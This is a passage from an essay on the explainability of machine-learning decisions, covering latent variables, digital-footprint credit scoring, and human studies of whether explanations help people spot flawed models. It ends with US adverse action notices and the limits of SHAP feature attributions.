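In Housman's story, initiative is a latent variable, an unmeasured characteristic that explains a statistical link between two measured ones. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 workers have initiative, and the browser itself has no effect on whether a worker stays. Of the workers with initiative, 60 percent install their own browser, compared with 20 percent of the others. Workers with initiative have a 70 percent chance of staying for a year, compared with 50 percent for the others.

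| | Installed a browser | Used the default |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with initiative | 240 | 160 |
| Workers without initiative | 120 | 480 |
| Number who stay a year | 228 | 352 |
| Share who stay a year | 63% | 55% |

People who installed a browser are about 15 percent more likely to stay in their jobs, but installing it didn't cause them to stay. If the employer put Firefox on every computer, 580 workers would stay, the same number as before.

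The employer knows only which browser each person used and how long they stayed. If the hidden characteristic were youth, or owning a computer, the numbers could be the same. But an employer who wants to select for initiative might have no legitimate reason to select for youth. Even if the hidden characteristic is initiative, the browser is a poor measure of it. An employer who hired only people who had installed a browser would turn away 160 workers with initiative and accept 120 without it.

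An analyst can test a suspected latent variable by measuring it, as Housman did with computer skill. But when a relationship is truly nonintuitive, people may not know what to measure.

### Predicting default from a phone and an email address

In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) studied a simple but strange model. They obtained records of 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sent the goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each purchase was in effect a small loan. A purchase counted as a default if the customer had not paid after three reminders.

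The shop had a conventional score from a credit bureau for 94 percent of purchases. It also recorded ten facts that customers revealed just by using the website, such as their type of device, their email provider and whether they mistyped their email address. Berg and colleagues call these facts a digital footprint. Among customers with a bureau score, default rates varied widely:

| Customers | Default rate |
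|---|---|
| All | 0.94% |
| Ordered from a desktop computer | 0.74% |
| Ordered from a mobile phone | 2.14% |
| Used Apple's iOS | 1.07% |
| Used Android | 1.79% |
| Email from T-online, a premium provider | 0.51% |
| Email from Yahoo | 1.96% |
| Mistyped their email address | 5.09% |
| Mac and T-online | 0.36% |
| Android and Yahoo | 4.30% |

Among the tenth of customers with the worst bureau scores, 2.69 percent defaulted, well below the rate for customers who used both Android and Yahoo.

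Berg and colleagues then put the footprint facts into a logistic regression, the method used to build ordinary scorecards. They compared the resulting score with the bureau score by the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a score rates a randomly chosen customer who defaulted as a greater risk than a randomly chosen customer who paid. Guessing gives 50 percent and a perfect score gives 100.

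| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Credit bureau score | 68.3% |
| Digital footprint | 69.6% |
| Both | 73.6% |

The two scores were only about 10 percent correlated, so each added information that the other lacked. When Berg and colleagues built the model on half of the customers and tested it on the other half, the footprint's AUC fell by less than one percentage point, so the result did not come just from fitting old records closely. The AUC was almost as high for people with no bureau score (68.3 percent) as for the rest (68.8 percent).

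These debts were small, averaging 318 euros, and the shop had already screened out the customers it considered riskiest. Wang (2019), in *Discussion of "On the Rise of FinTechs"*, found the evidence convincing but raised minor concerns about customer selection and longer loans. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) say in the published study that footprint variables "match" the information in bureau scores, whereas the working paper had said "equal or exceed".

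Some of this model seems unintuitive at most. T-online email comes with a paid internet package and its customers tend to be richer, and earlier research found that owning an iOS device was one of the best predictors of a high income. Berg and colleagues also suggest that late-night shopping may reflect poor self-control. But they do not try to identify a single reason for each link, and they note that owning an iPhone could also be a sign of status-seeking. That would have been quite a good explanation if iPhone owners had defaulted more often.

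The typing error is harder to make sense of. A customer who mistypes her address may be careless with bills too, or in a hurry, or using a small phone keyboard. The keyboard cannot be the whole explanation, because customers who made the error still had about five times the odds of default after controlling for device. Only about 1 percent of orders had such an error, but a customer turned down for one would have trouble judging whether the reason was good.

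Researchers have since examined other everyday data. In *Using Grocery Data for Credit Decisions*, Anderson, Yang and Lee (2025) found that grocery purchase data improved lending decisions, particularly for people without a credit score, and that the benefit shrank as borrowers built up a credit history. Blumberg's *How Shopping Data Could Upend Credit Score System* reports Lee's view that people who often buy healthy food or items on sale are probably better borrowers. Interest is also growing where few people have credit files. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) describes Kenyan lenders turning to new data on consumer behavior because default rates on digital loans have reached 40 percent. It also cites a Rwandan study where airtime top-up records alone predicted about as well as far more extensive customer data.

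### Face validity

In social science, a measure has face validity if it seems credible because it fits what people already understand about the subject. A questionnaire about anxiety that asks how often people worry has face validity, but one that asks for their favorite color does not, even if the answers predict anxiety.

According to Selbst and Barocas, people who object to nonintuitive rules want something like face validity, meaning that a rule should rest on reasoning that fits their understanding of the matter. More disclosure would not satisfy them, because they already know what the rule is.

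Face validity is a subjective impression and may not match predictive accuracy. A history of changing jobs seemed likely to predict quitting but didn't, while an email provider seems irrelevant to debt but helped predict it. Still, the impression can expose serious errors, as when doctors saw that a model had associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

### Would causes be better than correlations?

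Critics often complain that machine learning relies on "mere correlation". Selbst and Barocas think these critics are really objecting to correlations that do not fit a familiar causal story. In their view, anyone who responds with the natural remedy of allowing only features that cause the outcome has misidentified the complaint.

Ordinary credit scoring supports them. Hardly anyone objects when a lender considers late payments, but a late credit card payment usually does little to cause a default on a different loan two years later. Strained finances or poor habits are more likely to cause both. The late payment is a sign of a latent variable, as the browser is in Housman's story. A rule that allowed only causal features could exclude some of the most intuitive facts in a credit file.

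It could also let in some very strange ones. Suppose a city assigns apartments by lottery, and tenants on higher floors later default on loans more often. Because the lottery makes the groups comparable, a large and consistent difference would be good evidence that living higher up causes default, even though nobody would know how. A ninth-floor tenant who was denied a loan for this reason would be as baffled as the job seeker rejected because of their browser.

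Selbst and Barocas add that mood, sleep, food and many other things can affect what a person does. An accurate causal model of repayment might therefore be at least as complicated as a machine-learned one.

Selbst and Barocas are less convincing about the uses of causal knowledge. They say its only advantage would be more reliable predictions, because causal models would be deterministic. But causes often only change the odds. Smoking causes lung cancer, yet most smokers never get it. People can also use causal knowledge to tell when a relationship will break down.

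If initiative explains the correlation with browser choice, it should disappear among people who own Chromebooks, which come with Chrome installed. If the explanation is instead that Firefox and Chrome users were more likely to own a computer, the correlation might hold among Chromebook owners but fail once most people applied by phone. An employer who knew only the correlation would not know to expect either failure.

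Lenders can weaken a rule by using it. Berg and colleagues discuss this problem, citing the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns in past data may change when people respond to a new policy. The footprint will stop being informative if risky borrowers can easily imitate safe ones, but it may stay informative, or even become more so, if imitation is hard enough. Berg and colleagues count typing mistakes among the habits that people would have to change, but that one seems easy to fix, since someone who knew that a typo could lead to a rejection would check her address twice.

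A lender could instead wait for the rule to fail and then replace it. The furniture shop would learn of defaults after about three and a half months, but a mortgage lender might need years. A lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it could keep rejecting good borrowers without noticing. Causal knowledge is therefore more useful than Selbst and Barocas allow, at least for judging whether a rule will stay accurate.

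Knowing why a rule predicts default helps a lender tell when the rule will stop working, but it does less to show whether anyone should use the rule. Suppose a lender counts living on the ninth floor against applicants, and researchers discover that noise from the elevator machinery keeps tenants there awake and that exhausted people miss more payments. The lender could then predict that soundproofing would end the problem. A tenant could still ask why she should be denied a loan because of bad soundproofing, but she could make that argument only because she knew how living on the ninth floor led to default, not just that it did.

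## Intuition as the bridge from explanation to judgment

Selbst and Barocas believe that most people who demand an explanation of a model want to judge whether its rules are acceptable. Their argument that explanation alone cannot settle this has four premises:

1. The law mostly wants to evaluate the basis of a decision, and values explanation as a means to that end.
2. A description of a model's rules does not say whether the rules are justified.
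3. People get from the description to a judgment by using their intuition.
4. People value machine learning largely because it finds patterns that intuition would miss.

If all four are true, people cannot use intuition to judge the patterns that make machine learning useful, so they need a default rule. They could keep every relationship that is not obviously wrong, or reject every relationship that is not obviously right.

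### Asthma, snow and skin cancer

In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted how patients with pneumonia would fare and had learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. Anyone who knows a little about the two diseases would expect the opposite, since both affect breathing. But the pattern in the hospital records was real, because patients with asthma monitored their breathing and went to the hospital sooner, and the staff considered them high-risk and treated them faster. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely wait might have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive. Caruana and colleagues concluded that a model should be simple enough for experts to compare its rules with what they already know.

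The other well-known example needs no medical knowledge. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues used the approximation method LIME to examine a model that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They found that it relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background. Selbst and Barocas think this example is so persuasive because everybody recognizes snow and knows it is not part of a wolf, and because it is easy to see how the mistake came about, since wolves often live in snowy places. They admit in a footnote that while writing the passage they disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow and had to look it up, though the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

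Selbst and Barocas then imagine that the pneumonia model had linked a lower risk of death to skin cancer instead of asthma. A doctor could read that rule as easily as the first one, but she would have no strong expectation to compare it with. Perhaps people who have had skin cancer see their doctors more often, so their doctors catch pneumonia early. Or the link may be an accident of one hospital's records. She could neither dismiss the rule as an error nor endorse it.

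Whether the hospital keeps the skin-cancer rule would then depend on which default it adopts, since the evidence about skin cancer would be the same either way. Caruana and Ribeiro look for relationships that are plainly wrong and remove them, so under their approach the hospital would keep the rule. Some legal scholars, worried about discrimination, would presume against any relationship that nobody can make sense of, so under theirs the hospital would remove the rule.

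### Three reasons for wanting an explanation

People may deserve an explanation whether or not anyone uses it to evaluate the decision. In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, a faceless bureaucracy makes grave decisions about a man who never learns the reasons. Even if every decision were correct, this would be a terrible way to treat him. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people care a great deal about how they are treated. They may consider a legal proceeding fair, even when they lose, if they are shown respect, which can mean openness, consistency or just politeness.

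Selbst and Barocas accept that explanation has value as a form of respect, but say that they lack the space and expertise to discuss it adequately. They add that this value does not automatically outweigh accuracy or fairness when it conflicts with them, and that it gives little guidance about what kind of explanation to provide. Tyler's findings also suggest that if a courteous explanation makes people more willing to accept decisions, it could make them more willing to accept bad ones.

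Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) raise this worry in *The Case Against Explainability*. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: to make decisions better and more just, to support due process, to respect people as autonomous agents, and to strengthen the decision maker's authority. Most of these depend on how the duty to give reasons affects a human decision maker. A judge who knows she will have to write an opinion is likely to think more carefully and to avoid a ruling she could not defend, but a model calculates the same score whether or not anyone will explain it afterwards. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explaining AI decisions to the people affected serves only the last purpose well. Such explanations could therefore give a system more authority without improving its decisions.

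This seems too pessimistic about the first purpose, because people still choose a model's features, and a duty to explain can influence their choices, as it seems to have done in US lending. But the list of purposes counts against premise 1 as a description of all of the law, because respect, unlike better decisions and due process, does not depend on somebody judging the reasons.

People also want explanations so that they can get a better result next time. The applicant who used 95 percent of his credit limit could pay down his debt if he knew this was the problem. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh combines this practical reason with respect for people. She argues that people need to know the rules institutions apply to them so they can plan around those rules and object to unfair treatment, which she calls informed self-advocacy.

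Selbst and Barocas think practical advice is useful but takes the rules as given. The job seeker with the wrong browser could install Firefox in five minutes and apply again. Her score would go up without anyone asking whether an employer should care about browsers. They also object that such advice makes applicants responsible for avoiding bad decisions, when that responsibility should fall on the system's designers. Vredenburgh's self-advocacy goes further because it includes objecting to a rule. But to object, the job seeker needs some basis for saying the rule is wrong, which means she still has to evaluate it.

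That is the third reason for wanting an explanation, and the one Selbst and Barocas care about most. They quote the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that a model must be interpretable before people can even begin to discuss whether it is acceptable. Selbst and Barocas then ask what people would say in that discussion.

### Can an explanation be enough to judge a decision?

A lender might refuse people who recently went bankrupt, or people who apply after noon. Both rules can be stated in one sentence, but the first seems justified without further explanation only because readers already know what bankruptcy suggests about a person's finances.

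The philosopher John Zerilli is more optimistic in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. He argues that a brief explanation is often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, provided it also helps people predict what the system will do. His model is the way people explain themselves. If a town council bans tall buildings, hearing that it wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban would do so is far more useful than seeing scans of the councillors' brains.

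Zerilli thinks people can explain a model in similar terms. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win. The assumption can work whether or not the computer literally wants anything. The "beliefs" of a model that scores prisoners for parole would include the generalizations it drew from past cases. Suppose one of these was that Hispanic heritage, together with a sibling's conviction for union picketing, signals a high risk of crime. Knowing this would be enough for a prisoner to challenge the score, without understanding any of the calculations. For the same reason, Zerilli says that the word "snow" is all people need to reject the wolf classifier's reasoning.

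These examples work, but the reader already knows what to think of each one. Zerilli himself says that an explanation lets people assess a decision but does not justify it. To assess it, they also need relevant background knowledge, such as what prudent lending or a fair sentence looks like. This is very close to premise 2. Citing Selbst and Barocas, he also concedes that a correlation may baffle people even after they have learned everything about it, and that in such cases even a rich explanation may not be enough. He mainly disagrees with those who insist on complete and faithful accounts of how a model works. He seems right about this, at least in the easy cases, where a short explanation that predicts well can be enough to reject a bad rule.

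Maya Krishnan, also a philosopher, argues in *Against Interpretability* that interpretability is an unclear notion, and that people can often achieve what they want from it, such as detecting discrimination, by other means. A regulator might therefore be able to measure how accurate the predictions are and how the decisions affect different groups, without needing a description of the rules.

The pneumonia model shows what such tests can miss. Patients with asthma had done well in all the old records, including any that the developers held back for testing, so the model would have passed. Someone could have found the problem without looking at the model, by studying how the hospital treated each group of patients. But a hospital treats many groups, and Caruana and colleagues knew to look at asthma because the model's rule about it was strange.

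### Do people catch errors when they can see the rules?

Selbst and Barocas claim that people usually rely on intuition to judge a rule, and regulators have recommended doing so. In 2011 the Federal Reserve advised banks to have experts "check the intuition behind the outcomes and confirm that the results make sense". But people can judge some rules without intuition. If a lender's model uses race, a lawyer can point to the statute that forbids it.

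This advice assumes that people who look at a model will notice when something is wrong. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the New York model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Seeing that figure usually made the error harder to spot, though not in every experiment.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the error |
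|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to typical US levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

People in the third experiment had to think about each apartment before they saw any of the model's numbers, which may be why the numbers did not distract them. The first experiment also had a group with no model. This group priced ordinary apartments less accurately than everyone else but did better on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced.

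Seeing the weights did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves. They used the large weight on bathrooms to work out where the model would go wrong and designed the odd apartments accordingly, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Like Caruana and colleagues, they were looking for an error, while the participants were only trying to guess prices. The participants were also laypeople working with one kind of model in one domain, and the researchers warn that experts might behave differently.

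In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted from US census records whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Each participant also had one of two popular tools for showing how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions. The researchers had tampered with the data. For instance, they had changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

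Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump at 38. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. Participants did better on some other problems, and ten doubted that a model built on 1994 data would still work. On average, they found 2.5 of the six problems and rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

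Studies of doctors are not much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own and 87.7 percent with an AI prediction. When they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction, they were right 88.5 percent of the time, but the further gain was not statistically significant. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI system with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognize the bias.

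An explanation can also be accurate but leave out what matters. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, the model was right 93.7 percent of the time, but a model that predicted a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8 percent of the time.

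The 83 participants each judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had made the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and short profiles of similar people. Everything in these displays was true, but none of it revealed the model's rule. People in the third group agreed with the model 83 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the others, and they trusted it more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people noticed a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups shown more information. One participant praised the model for having "no racial or gender bias", and none of the participants fully worked out what it was doing.

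Correll and colleagues deliberately hid the rule, so their result does not show whether people would accept it if they saw it. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, give some reason to think they would not. In a series of studies with 818 non-experts, they compared different charts of how biased models make decisions such as loan approvals. Charts that explicitly showed the effect of each feature helped people understand the model better. People who understood it better were also more likely to notice its bias, and they trusted it less. The effect on detecting bias was fairly small, and Kaufman and colleagues also raised people's trust by making the same bias less noticeable in the chart.

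*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports another benefit, in parole decisions. The explanations stated how biased the model was and how much each feature contributed to the bias, so people did not have to find the problem themselves from a description of the model's rules. The researchers had no access to the model behind COMPAS, so they generated these explanations from random numbers. The study therefore tests how people react to information about bias, and somebody would still have to produce that information for a real model.

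In most of these studies, people did better when a warning, an explicit figure or a measure of bias drew their attention to the problem, and badly when they had to find it among a lot of other information. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether it was right or wrong. It also cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations seldom help because they do not let people check the model's answer. The snow example is an exception, because anyone can check by looking at the photograph.

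So premise 3 may correctly describe how people judge models but still overstate how reliable their intuition is. Selbst and Barocas assume that intuition will at least catch the obviously bad rules, but most people in these experiments missed several errors that were obvious once somebody pointed them out.

### Stories for false relationships

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same model and tools. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the charts so that the least important features appeared to be the most important, and vice versa. If people were judging the charts by what they knew about income, the false ones should have seemed odd.

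People who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were about as confident as everyone else that the explanations were reasonable, and they considered the model just as ready for use. Few people in either group mentioned any suspicion. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model as ready to deploy.

Some participants wrote explanations to fit the charts they saw. One participant with a false chart explained that a college education, a full-time private-sector job, a spouse and being white all pointed to a high income, which "makes actual sense". Another, whose chart was genuine, approved of the model's prediction that widowed people earn more, reasoning that they were more likely to inherit assets. This explanation kept the participant from questioning the model further, even though an inheritance is not earnings.

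Data scientists with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Bad explanations also do not always increase trust. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, some studies found that even incorrect explanations increased it, while others found that nonsensical ones reduced it.

This evidence suggests that people often do judge strange patterns intuitively, contrary to the earlier conclusion, because they find it hard to leave a pattern unexplained. Housman and Grant both had a theory about web browsers, and a doctor who saw the skin-cancer rule would probably soon have a theory about that. Selbst and Barocas warn against such "just so" stories, which feel coherent but are unreliable. Having a story like this may be worse than having no explanation, because a reviewer who can't explain a rule knows she needs more evidence,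 while one who has thought of a good story may believe she already has it.

A reviewer could protect herself by copying the researchers' method. Before she sees the model, a colleague could show her two versions of each relationship, one real and one reversed, and ask her to explain both. If she finds the reversed version just as easy to explain, her explanation of the real one is not evidence that the rule is sound.

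### Are strange patterns worth having?

One objection to premise 4 is that nobody needs the strange patterns, because models that people can understand often predict just as well. In Kaur and colleagues' study, the simpler model was right 90.7 percent of the time on new cases and the more complex one 90.4 percent. But a simple model can still be nonintuitive. Berg and colleagues' model of online shoppers was an ordinary logistic regression, yet it used typing errors to make predictions. The useful comparison is therefore between models with and without strange features. At the furniture shop, adding the digital footprint to the credit bureau score made the predictions more accurate, an improvement the shop would have lost by using only familiar credit data. Another lender might find that strange features add nothing, and it could then leave them out without losing accuracy.

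Premise 4 also has a gap in its logic. People may not intuitively expect a pattern but can still judge it well once they see it, as with the numbers in fraudsters' email addresses. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns like this one. The conclusion follows only if much of that value comes from patterns that people still cannot judge after seeing them. The browser rule may be one, but the skin-cancer rule is invented, and Selbst and Barocas do not estimate how common such patterns are. Their argument applies fully wherever these patterns occur, but it is hard to say how much of machine learning that covers.

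### Human reasons and unexplained medicines

Some critics think the debate holds machines to an unfair standard. A loan officer cannot describe what happens in her brain when she turns somebody down, and nobody expects her to. Zerilli argues that a machine that takes over a human job should normally be held to the same standard as the human. Brains are at least as hard to follow as neural networks, and people accept ordinary reasons from each other. He also sees an advantage for machines, since a parole officer may secretly have something to gain from a prisoner's release, while a model that only predicts from past cases has no such motives.

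This is a good objection to anyone who demands a complete account of a model's calculations, but it is much weaker against a complaint about nonintuitive rules, because that complaint applies to people as well. If a loan officer said that she had refused an applicant for applying after noon, the applicant would be just as baffled and just as entitled to ask why. Loan officers seldom give reasons like that, and when they do, the applicant can question them further. The officer might say that late applications tend to be rushed, and the applicant could answer that hers was not. A model that found the same pattern in old loan records provides no reason beyond the pattern itself.

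The comparison may also make people's explanations look better than they are. Zerilli allows that the reasons people give may rarely let anyone predict their decisions. If so, the sensible response would be to trust a loan officer's explanations less rather than to trust a model's more.

Medicine seems to offer a better defense of strange rules. In a 2019 article on black-box medical decisions, the philosopher Alex John London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and still don't fully understand why lithium stabilizes mood. They use these drugs because careful studies show that the drugs help. London thinks we should likewise require evidence that medical AI is accurate and reliable, and that this matters more than whether anyone can explain it.

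The analogy depends on what kind of proof the developer offers. A clinical trial assigns the drug at random, so a difference between the groups shows what the drug does. A test on old hospital records cannot show what will happen when doctors start acting on a model's predictions, which is why the pneumonia model could have passed one and still done harm. A hospital could run a proper trial by using the model on some randomly chosen wards and comparing the results with the rest. This would work very well for the skin-cancer rule, because nobody would need to explain why the rule made sense. But some patients might have died before a trial revealed the problem with asthma, which Caruana and colleagues found just by reading the rules.

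Lenders and employers could run trials too. A lender could approve a random sample of the applicants its model rejects and see how many repay. That would be better evidence than anyone's intuition about whether a strange rule predicts default. But a patient takes lithium for her own benefit and can usually refuse it, whereas a job seeker rejected because of her browser is harmed by a rule that benefits the employer. Proof that the rule works does not explain why she should have to bear that harm.

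## Giving reasons for a single decision

A US lender must give a rejected applicant reasons for its decision, but it does not have to convince her that its rules are fair. The letter containing those reasons, called an adverse action notice, is an example of what Selbst and Barocas call an outcome-based explanation, which states the facts that affected a single decision but not the rules that made those facts relevant.

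A lender that uses a traditional scorecard can read the reasons for a decision directly from it, but one whose model has hundreds of interacting features needs a post hoc explanation, an account of the model that a separate method produces afterwards. Such methods seem to let lenders use a model that nobody can follow and still obey the law.

### The adverse action notice

The Fair Credit Reporting Act at first regulated credit reports, not the decisions that lenders based on them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination in those decisions on the basis of sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds. It also required lenders to state their specific reasons whenever they refuse an application, close an account, worsen its terms or decline to raise a credit limit.

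The Fair Credit Reporting Act has its own notice requirement. It covers anyone who takes adverse action because of information in a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers, according to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023). This is one reason it matters whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. If it is, employers who reject people because of its rankings may owe them notices.

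The Federal Reserve Board implemented the lending requirement through Regulation B, which requires a notice to be specific and give the "principal reason(s)" for the decision. A lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or scored too low. The regulation's sample form lists 24 reasons, such as "no credit file", "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", the last being "other", with a space to fill in. Lenders don't have to use the form, but most keep to its reasons because proper use of it protects them from liability.

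Official guidance says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Four is not a strict limit under Regulation B, though lenders treat it as one. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose up to four key factors that lowered a credit score, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. Disclosing only those factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, since a low credit score may not be why the lender refused the loan.

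Official guidance on the regulation also requires a lender to disclose an actual reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender "need not describe how or why" the feature hurt her, so it can write "length of residence" without saying whether she has lived at her address for too long or not long enough. Under the scorecard that Taylor found, an applicant who had been at her address for two years would have raised her score at once by moving, but a notice that listed "length of residence" would probably have led her to stay.

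So the regulation already allowed for nonintuitive features in ordinary scorecards, and it required lenders to name them but not to justify them. That fits Selbst and Barocas's view that the law has focused on describing decisions.

According to Selbst and Barocas, the notices are meant to alert people to an adverse decision, teach them how to get a better one, and prevent discrimination. They serve the second purpose well when the reason is "no credit file" or "unable to verify income", because the applicant can see what to do, but less well when it is "length of employment". The applicant who scored 75 on the first scorecard above lost points both for a new job and for using 95 percent of his credit limit. Two years in the job would raise his score only to 90, short of the 100 he needs, but reducing his balance to 90 percent of the limit would raise it to 100 now. A notice listing both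 reasons would be accurate but would not show which change would get him to 100.

Notices also help people find mistakes. If someone who has never been bankrupt reads "bankruptcy" on her notice, she learns both that her file is wrong and that the error counted against her. Rodríguez, the prisoner with the faulty COMPAS form, could establish only that his form was wrong.

### One point short

Taylor also imagined a scorecard with eight features, such as the applicant's occupation, whether he rents his home and whether it has a telephone. Selbst and Barocas use it to show that specific reasons can be uninformative even when the model only adds up points. In the invented version below, the cutoff is 70 and the applicant scores 69.

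| Feature | Applicant | His points | Highest possible | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | rents | 8 | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| Home phone | none | 0 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Occupation | clerk | 12 | 20 | 17 | 11 |
| Time at address | 2 years | 9 | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Time in job | 1 year | 10 | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| Bank accounts | checking only | 11 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
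| Credit references | two | 13 | 17 | 14 | 10 |
| Age of car | 8 years | 6 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **69** | **116** | **92** | **71** |

The applicant could have scored higher on all eight features, and one more point on any of them would have got him the loan. The lender could therefore truthfully give all eight as principal reasons. If it gives only four, it has to leave out four that are just as valid, and Selbst and Barocas think such an arbitrary choice goes against the instruction to be specific.

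In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) describe two methods that the official guidance has suggested since 1985 for choosing the principal reasons. In both, the lender picks the features on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average, which can be that of all applicants or of those who scored at or slightly above the cutoff.

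Compared with all applicants, this man falls furthest behind on time in his job (6 points), home phone and occupation (5 each) and housing (3). Compared with people who just passed, he is behind only on home phone (5), housing (2) and bank accounts (1), and he does slightly better on time in his job and occupation. Both lists would be accurate, but only a reader of the first would think his work was a large part of the problem. Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

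### Dividing the blame

Lenders with more complex models often turn to feature attribution, which calculates how much each feature raised or lowered a single output. The best-known kind, SHAP, comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together, and in 2017 the computer scientists Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularized applying his idea to models.

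Let $N$ be the set of $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the average score the model gives when the features in a subset $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have values from some comparison group. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the score when feature $i$ switches to the applicant's value. That change may depend on which features have already switched, so the formula averages it over every possible order. The results for all the features add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of the comparison group.

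In a model that just adds up points, the order of the features makes no difference, and a feature's Shapley value is the applicant's points for it minus the comparison group's average. With all applicants as the comparison group, this gives −6 for time in job and −3 for housing in the example above. For an ordinary scorecard, the Shapley value is therefore the same as one of the methods that regulators suggested in 1985. It also has the same weakness, because another comparison group would give different values.

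The order matters once features interact. Suppose a lender needs a score of 100 and deducts 10 points only from applicants who both have a new job and are close to their credit limit:

| | Well below credit limit | Close to credit limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Established job** | 103 | 103 |
| **New job** | 103 | 93 |

An applicant with both problems scores 93. Compared with somebody who has neither, the Shapley value of her new job is

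$$\phi_{\text{job}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(103 - 103) + \tfrac{1}{2}(93 - 103) = -5$$

If the job changes first, she loses no points, and if it changes second, she loses 10, for an average of 5. The calculation for her credit limit is the same, so each feature accounts for 5 points of the loss.

Fixing either problem would raise her score to 103, but she might reasonably conclude that fixing one would raise it only to 98, leaving her 2 points short. A competitor that deducts 5 points for a new job and another 5 for being close to the limit would produce identical attributions, but its applicant would have to fix both problems. Nobody could tell from the attributions alone which of the two scoring methods a lender used.

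The problem extends beyond tiny examples. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for reasonably rich classes of models, SHAP and similar methods can be no better than random guessing at showing how a model would respond if a feature changed. The theorem does not show that these methods always fail, but it does mean that an attribution alone is not evidence of what would happen if the applicant acted differently.

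An attribution can also count a fact against an applicant when that fact made no difference to the score. Suppose a model gives 40 points to anyone with a past bankruptcy, regardless of income. It gives everyone else 120 points for a high income and 80 for a low one. The applicant has a past bankruptcy and a low income. The comparison group has one person with each of the four combinations of bankruptcy history and income, so its average score is 70.

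| Known about the applicant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 |
| Bankruptcy only | 40 |
| Low income only | 60 |
| Both | 40 |

The Shapley value of her income is half of (60 − 70) plus half of (40 − 40), or −5, and the value of her bankruptcy is −25. Yet she would have scored 40 however high her income was. If the lender gave "income" as a principal reason, she might spend years trying to earn more without raising her score. Olivier Létoffé, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva discussed failures of this general kind in 2025 and proposed a different definition of the attribution score that avoids the known cases.

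Shapley values are also hard to compute exactly. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 subsets to consider, so for many large models software estimates the values from a sample.

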